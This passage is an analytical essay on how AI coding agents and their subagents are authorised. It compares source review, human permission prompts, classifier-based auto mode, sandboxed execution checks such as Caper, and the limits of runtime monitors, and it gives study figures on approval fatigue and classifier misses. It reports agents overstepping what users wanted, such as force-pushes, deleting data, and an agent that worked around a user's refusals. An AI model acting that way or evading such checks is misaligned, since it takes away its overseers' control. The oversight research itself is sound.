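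A subagent with a shell can type ten commands or put them in a file and run the file. If the effects are the same, it would be odd to permit the commands but forbid the file. A reviewer who accepted "tools: shell" should expect subagents to write small scripts.

But a second script can do things the reviewer had no reason to expect. It might start more agents, or schedule itself to run every night after the workflow has finished. In agency law, a representative needs the principal's authority to appoint someone else to do part of the work, and remains responsible to the principal for that person's conduct. If this rule is a fair guide, permission to fix an issue doesn't automatically include permission to set up further agents. On the broad view it does, and those agents could write a third script under the same approval. With each step, we can infer less about what is happening from what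 the reviewer originally read.

### Where the views agree

Under all three views, no further approval is needed for version A to label issue 137, or for a script to delete a folder that really contains only leftovers.

They also agree that a person or organisation must answer for the result in all six cases. A supporter of the limited view can say that nobody permitted the change to the deployment settings and still expect whoever ran version B to repair the settings.

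The disagreement is largest when a program can do serious damage that its source code neither specifies nor limits. Suppose version B's subagents worked in disposable copies of the project, without network access or passwords, and could only hand back a proposed change. The subagent could still edit the deployment settings and write a second script, but its edit would be a few lines in a proposal that the maintainer could reject, and the script would disappear with the copy. Under all three views, the run could then go ahead based on the review.

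## Approving actions and effects during the run

On the separate view, accepting version B's source doesn't permit its deletions, so something has to check the deletion of the test data just before it happens. The check could come from a person answering a prompt, a second model, or software that tries the command in a safe place first.

A check at that moment shows the person at the prompt the actual command, including the directory's name, whereas the reviewer saw the words "tools: shell". A maintainer who reads and understands that command and clicks "yes" has permitted that deletion, which they could not have done by reading version B's source. The prompt can still omit the most important fact, such as that this is the only copy.

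### How closely people look at prompts

Approval during a run usually comes from asking a person. In *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem*, Wang, Li and Tian (2026) found that 15 of 21 agent products ask users to approve some actions as they come up. They argue that asking is necessary because only the user knows what the user wants. But they point out that a single request to restructure a login module can produce dozens of prompts. People who get that many tend to stop reading them, which is known as approval fatigue. According to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, users accept 93% of Claude Code's permission prompts.

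That figure is hard to interpret on its own. If 93% of the requests were harmless, a user who read every one carefully would also accept 93%. We need to know how closely people read the requests and whether they refuse the ones they should.

Developers who review code carefully don't necessarily review actions carefully before approving them. *From Delegation to Action Approval*, the survey of 203 developers, covered seven types of action, such as running destructive commands, reading files that contain secrets and using the internet. Of the developers who carefully review most or all of their agents' code, 61% (64 of 105) said they often approve at least one of these types without close review, compared with 67% (65 of 97) of the others. The difference isn't statistically significant, but the groups are too small to rule out a moderate one.

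Developers who inspect diffs, which show line by line what a change adds and removes, were a partial exception. They were less likely to approve four of the seven types without a close look, including destructive commands and access to secrets. The researchers suggest that people have something concrete to check when they read a diff, whereas they have to predict what a command will do when they answer a prompt.

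Knowing about the dangers didn't seem to make developers more careful. Of those who had heard of security or privacy problems with agents, 70% often approved some type of action without close review, compared with 43% of those who hadn't. The gap remained after the researchers adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents, which matters because heavy users may both hear of more problems and approve more actions without close review.

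These habits are self-reported, and approving a familiar command without studying it can be sensible. Many developers also monitor agents in other ways. In the same survey, 57% said they watch the agent's output and step in when needed. Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026), in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, interviewed 17 experienced developers, twelve of them at Microsoft, who also set limits beforehand, planned the work with the agent and reviewed the result. Some took passing tests as proof that the code was correct, but tests wouldn't reveal a missing directory unless one of them depended on it.

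For *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 practitioners and then surveyed 115. Of the 107 who answered the questions about permissions, 48% said they read requests carefully, 34% skim them and 21% approve by default. A third had become less careful over time, but 77% said they look harder at requests to write, delete or gain extra privileges.

One interviewee refused several requests from an agent, which then stopped asking and continued in another way. The interviewee couldn't tell whether the new method respected the refusals. A "no" at a prompt blocks one action, but the person may have meant to rule out the whole approach.

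Salerno and colleagues also warn against treating repeated approvals as a lasting preference, since they may come from tiredness or a deadline. This is a problem for agents that learn when to ask. In *Hedwig*, Shukla, Feng and Wang (2026) describe an agent that adjusts how often it prompts based on how the developer responded to similar actions. In their test, a simulated developer who approved at least 90% of requests counted as preferring fewer prompts. A Claude Code user who accepts 93% of prompts out of fatigue would count as well. Hedwig also factors in how carefully the developer reviews changes, which should help, and it always enforces any strict limits the developer has written.

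### What people do with requests they should refuse

Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, had 113 people from outside the software industry supervise a simulated assistant through a day of 18 actions. Eleven were necessary for the day's tasks, and seven went beyond them, including buying a 25-dollar airport lounge pass, reading recent bank transactions and permanently deleting an old timesheet.

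One group approved or refused every action. In the second group, a model allowed some actions and referred the rest to the participant. The third group set four rules beforehand, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of spending money, sending or publishing things, deleting things and reading private information.

People who decided on every action blocked 59.6% of the excessive ones, and those who had the model's help blocked 53.9%. Participants who set their own rules blocked 39.6% (97 of 245). They had chosen "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, so they still got prompts for most decisions, and they approved two thirds of the excessive actions they saw in those prompts.

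In the second group, the model referred all seven excessive actions to people for approval, so every one that went ahead had a person's approval. People approved 46% of the excessive actions, even though the model had reduced the number of prompts from 18 to 10. Ten prompts are hardly enough to tire anyone, so fatigue probably isn't the whole explanation.

Some of these approvals may not have been mistakes, though. Yan counted an action as excessive if the assigned tasks didn't require it. Nearly everyone approved a phone call to the airport to confirm the flight, which many real travellers might want. Someone who reads that request and agrees has permitted the call, even if the task didn't require it. The participants also had no money or files of their own at stake. And Yan recruited extra people for the rule-writing group after random assignment had ended, which makes the comparison with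 that group less reliable.

In another experiment, it is clearer which requests people should have refused. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) describes a user who tells an agent to send an auditor only the summary totals of some invoices. Several steps later, the agent asks to send the auditor report.csv. The user has approved this recipient and allows the agent to send files, but the agent has built this file from the raw invoices. If the prompt shows only the next action, the user can't notice the problem.

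Hossain and colleagues gave 80 volunteers 12 requests each, half of which broke a restriction like this one. Each volunteer saw one of four kinds of prompt.

| What the prompt showed | Forbidden requests approved | Harmless requests approved | Median time per decision |
| :- | -: | -: | -: |
| A short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 s |
| The exact details of the action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 s |
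| The details, the user's restriction and a log of earlier steps | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 s |
| The same facts, with their combined effect spelled out | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 s |

Most of the improvement came from showing people more facts. Spelling out the combined effect may have helped further, but that difference could be due to chance. Even with the best prompt, people approved about a quarter of the forbidden requests, and each decision took twice as long as with the simplest prompt. If each of version B's 200 subagents asked five questions, the maintainer would need more than nine hours to answer them all at that pace.

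### Letting a second model decide

Anthropic intends Claude Code's auto mode for people who would otherwise turn the prompts off. Actions that can't change anything, such as reading a file, go ahead without a check. Edits inside the project folder also skip the check, because people can review them through version control. Shell commands, web requests and new subagents go to the second model, the classifier.

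The classifier sees the user's messages and the agent's actions but not the agent's explanations, so those explanations can't influence its decisions. A fast first stage errs towards blocking, and a slower second stage rechecks whatever the first one flagged. When the classifier blocks an action, the agent receives the reason and tries another approach. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in total, Claude Code asks the user what to do, or ends the session if no user is available.

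Anthropic tested the classifier on 52 actions from real sessions in which an agent had tried to go further than the user wanted. It missed 17% of them, though with so few cases the true rate could plausibly be from about 9% to 30%. It wrongly blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions from Anthropic's employees.

In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier detected the danger but wrongly classified it as something the user had agreed to. A user who asks an agent to "clean up the PR", for example, hasn't agreed to a force-push, which overwrites a branch's history.

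This is a problem for the separate view as well as for the classifier. A person at a prompt can give a new permission, but a classifier can only estimate whether the user has already given one. That estimate depends on how much the user's earlier words permitted, which is the question the separate view was supposed to avoid. Supporters of the separate view could reply that anyone who turns on auto mode has agreed in advance to whatever the classifier allows. But that would be a very wide standing approval, much like the one they reject in the broad view.

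Subagents' actions are harder to classify because the instruction that starts a subagent can look like a request from the user. Claude Code therefore also runs the classifier when the agent delegates a task, while the classifier can still distinguish what the user requested from what the agent came up with, and again when the subagent returns its result. By then the subagent has already acted, and the second check only adds a warning.

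The classifier could still help version B a great deal. If each subagent has a 0.5% chance of attempting one unwanted act, and the classifier independently catches 83% of those acts, the chance of at least one getting through in a run of 200 falls from 63% to about 16%. This assumes that every unwanted act reaches the classifier, but a subagent's ordinary edit to the deployment settings inside the project folder would not trigger the check.

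Anthropic says auto mode is a big improvement on having no checks, but doesn't replace careful human review when the stakes are high.

### Programs that pause before a sensitive step

An agent-written program may make hundreds of calls after someone starts it. *Authorization you build*, a set of UT Austin lecture slides, notes that a coding agent's permission prompts cover the agent's own tools, not the calls that such a program makes to outside services. If the maintainer schedules version A to run every night, it will label issues without a permission prompt unless someone has built one in.

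Some newer frameworks, such as Gradion AI's freeact, build in this step. According to Gradion AI's *Approvals and permissions*, the user first approves the whole program. freeact then runs it and stops at each shell command and tool call that no saved rule covers. The prompt shows actual values in place of variable names, and freeact splits joined commands so that the user can decide on each part. The same process applies to subagents. Gradion AI says that approving a program doesn't give blanket permission for everything it does.

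freeact could have prevented a bug like Steam's. If the script had been a Python program, the prompt for its last command would have shown `rm -rf /*`, which looks alarming even to someone who has never read the code. But Steam used a shell script, and freeact approves a block of shell script as a whole. The user would then have seen the same text as Valve's own reviewers, with a variable name where the empty value would go.

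Cloudflare, which runs other people's websites and programs on its network, offers a similar feature called Code Mode. In the example from its *Human-in-the-loop knowledge base updates*, a model writes a short program that searches a collection of documents for onboarding instructions and saves a new page if there are none. The search runs immediately, but the developer has marked saving as needing approval, so the program pauses before that step to let the user see the proposed page. If the user approves, Cloudflare's software reruns the program from the start, reusing the recorded search result, and saves the page. The user can undo the save later because the developer has written a function that deletes the page.

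The pause can last long enough for conditions to change. If a colleague adds an onboarding page over the weekend and the user clicks "approve" on Monday, the program will still rely on Friday's search and save a second page. The UT Austin slides recommend rechecking the conditions just before the effect and letting approvals expire, after 15 minutes in their example. They also recommend tying each approval to an exact effect, such as which students will receive which grades, and asking again if any detail changes.

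Cloudflare's approach depends on developers to mark the right calls and write an undo function for each. Some effects, such as sending an email, cannot be undone.

### Running the command before deciding

A prompt or a classifier usually works from the text of a command, which may reveal very little about what the command will do. Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Shall We Approve?*, give the example of `make clean && make`, which is supposed to remove leftovers from earlier builds and then rebuild the program. A project file called the Makefile determines what `clean` removes. In one project it deletes only a folder of build results, while in another it deletes the source code and the project's history. Anyone who sees only the command can't tell the two projects apart.

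Wu and colleagues' system, Caper, runs the command first and decides afterwards:

1. Caper takes a snapshot of the container, the isolated environment in which the agent works.
2. It runs the command there with the network switched off. It records what the command does and holds back the output.
3. It reduces this record to a short report that covers changed files, attempted connections, output and any passwords or keys that the command read.
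4. A language model compares the report with the user's request.
5. If the model allows the command, Caper keeps the changes and gives the agent the output. Otherwise, it restores the snapshot and tells the agent why.

If the user asked for a clean build, the model can infer that the request covers deleting build results but not source code.

Wu and colleagues tested Caper on 682 tasks from SABER, a benchmark of ordinary programming requests for which the obvious approach causes harm, such as leaking a password or deleting data. With no approval at all, 19.7% of the tasks ended in harm, compared with 6.7% with Caper and between 14.8% and 21.2% with six existing systems. The low rate without approval makes these results less impressive.

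Claude Code's auto mode did best of the six, although its classifier in this test was an OpenAI model, not the one Anthropic uses. Caper's approver used the same OpenAI model. When Wu and colleagues replaced auto mode's classifier with Caper, the share of tasks that ended in harm fell from 14.8% to 10.0%. They had corrected some errors in SABER's grading beforehand, but Caper also did best under the original grading.

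Caper's protection lowered the share of SABER tasks that the agent safely completed from 57.4% with no approval to 48.6%, partly because the agent more often declined or stopped to ask the user.

The next test is more relevant to source review. Wu and colleagues built 102 tasks in which the user asks the agent to run a tool that does its job but also destroys a file. Each task has a safe version with the same request and command, but the tool does only its job. A good approver has to block the command in the dangerous version and allow it in the safe one. The table shows how the same approver did when given different information.

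| What the approver saw | Dangerous tasks that ended in harm | Safe twins blocked |
| :- | -: | -: |
| The conversation and the command | 17.6% | 61.8% |
| The same, plus a prediction of the effects | 3.9% | 61.8% |
| The same, plus the observed effects (Caper) | 7.8% | 1.0% |

Without any approval, 71.6% of the dangerous tasks ended in harm. When the approver saw only the conversation and the command, it prevented most of this harm, but by blocking many commands, including most of the harmless ones. Once it could see what a command had done, it blocked only one of the 102 safe twins.

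The middle row comes closest to source review, because a model read the command and the files it refers to and predicted what would happen. This prevented slightly more harm than observing the effects did, a difference of only four tasks. But the approver blocked 61.8% of the safe twins, including half of those whose source the model could read. Reading the source was therefore enough to find most of the dangers, but not to recognise that a safe tool was safe.

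A typical Caper decision took about three seconds, plus half a second for the sandbox, while the volunteers in Hossain and colleagues' experiment took at least 16 seconds with every kind of prompt.

The first major limit is that the report describes a single run. This doesn't matter much for that run, because Caper keeps the result of the execution it observed and doesn't run the command again, so the user gets the same file changes that the approver saw. But the same script may do something different the next time it runs, so each run needs a new check. Neither benchmark included an attacker who knew how Caper works.

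The second limit is that rollback works only inside the sandbox. Nobody can recall a message after it leaves, so Caper switches the network off. Version A couldn't work without the network, since it has to contact the model to get a label and the tracker to apply it. Wu and colleagues suggest redirecting such traffic to a stand-in that records each request and returns a placeholder. The record would show that version A queries a model about issue 137, but not which label the real model would return.

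Version B's subagents are a better fit. If the subagent working on issue 137 deleted the test data inside the container, the report would list the missing files, and the approver could compare them with the request to fix the issue. The approver might still allow the deletion if nothing indicated that the files mattered. Caper would then discard the snapshot, and the files could be recovered only from a backup.

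It also matters who judges the effects. YoloFS, one of the six existing systems, shows the agent a summary of its changes after each command and relies on the agent to undo any damage. In the 102 dangerous tasks, the agent undid something in 66 runs. Three of those runs ended in harm, compared with 33 of the 36 in which it undid nothing. The test left out the review that a person would normally do before the accumulated changes became permanent.

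Many developers would welcome this kind of control. The survey of 203 developers collected 175 usable answers about what would make them willing to give agents more freedom, and 59% of those answers called for agents whose actions are limited, visible or reversible.

### What a monitor can enforce

All these methods are meant to check effects as they happen. Saltzer and Schroeder gave the classic statement of this goal in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975). They called it *complete mediation*, which means that a system checks every access to every object for authority. They were also sceptical of systems that reuse the result of an earlier check to save time, because the authority may have changed since. A saved "don't ask again" reuses an earlier approval in this way.

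Today's systems fall short of this principle. Auto mode lets through edits inside the project, Caper checks only shell commands, and Cloudflare's programs pause only at calls a developer has marked. There are good reasons for these choices, such as speed, but the effects these systems miss need some other check.

Even a monitor that saw every step couldn't enforce every policy. Schneider's *Enforceable Security Policies* (2000) characterises the policies that a monitor can enforce by watching a program and stopping it when the next step would break the rules. Such a policy has to be a *safety property*, which means that it meets three conditions:

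1. The policy judges each run by itself, without comparing it with other runs.
2. Any run that breaks the policy does so at some definite step.
3. Nothing that happens after that step can put it right.

More formally, the last two conditions together mean that if a run breaks the policy, there is a number n such that every run with the same first n steps also breaks it.

A policy can depend on what happened earlier in the run. For example, "send nothing after reading the password file" is a safety property. To enforce it, the monitor only has to record whether the program has read the file and, if it has, stop the program at the first attempt to send something. With a record of where each file came from, a monitor could also enforce the rule that nothing built from the raw invoices goes to the auditor.

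"Every issue eventually gets an answer" is not a safety property, because the monitor can never conclude that the script has broken the policy. However long issue 137 has waited, an answer could still come.

Policies about influence fail the first condition. A maintainer might want to be sure that text from strangers has no effect on which files a subagent deletes. Checking whether the text of issue 137 made a difference would require comparing the run with another in which the text was different, but the monitor has data from only one run. It could enforce a stricter policy instead, such as forbidding all deletions once a subagent has read an issue.

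Basin (2012) refined Schneider's result by separating the steps a monitor can prevent from those it can only observe. For example, a monitor on the maintainer's system might stop a script from deleting "build-old" but be unable to stop a colleague from moving the test data there first. Other researchers proved that monitors can enforce more policies if they can also suppress or insert steps.

A safety property in this sense may have little to do with safety in the everyday sense. For example, "Change no file outside src" is a safety property that a monitor can enforce exactly. A monitor can't enforce "Delete nothing that the maintainer would want to keep", which is also a safety property, because the program's steps alone don't show what the maintainer wants to keep. A person or a model has to judge that, and both often get it wrong.

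### What reviewers can still catch

A check on individual actions can miss a problem with the total. If version A prompted the maintainer before each label, every request would look harmless, and the maintainer might approve 200 wrong labels one at a time. A reviewer reading the source code can see that the loop has no limit and ask for one.

On most computers, a check during the run would have found nothing wrong with the Steam script, but a reviewer or a tool like SaSh can find such a bug before anyone runs the program. Finding bugs before the run matters most for software that people run on their own machines, where there may be no sandbox and there may be nobody watching.

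Omissions are hard to detect from a program's actions. If an agent writes a web page and forgets the login check, the server does nothing unusual when it shows the page to a stranger. A code reviewer may notice the missing check, although experiments on code review suggest that many won't unless asked to look for security problems.

Some checks during a run depend on code review. Anthropic lets agents edit files inside the project because people can review those edits later. Caper observes the effects of harmful code only when a later command runs it. The code may run months after the agent wrote it, on a machine that doesn't use Caper.

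A reviewer can also help decide what the monitor should enforce. A reviewer who notices "tools: shell" in version B can refuse to accept the script until the monitor allows subagents to change files only in the folder src. If the test data is in another folder, the subagent working on issue 137 then can't delete it, even if nobody is there to answer a prompt.
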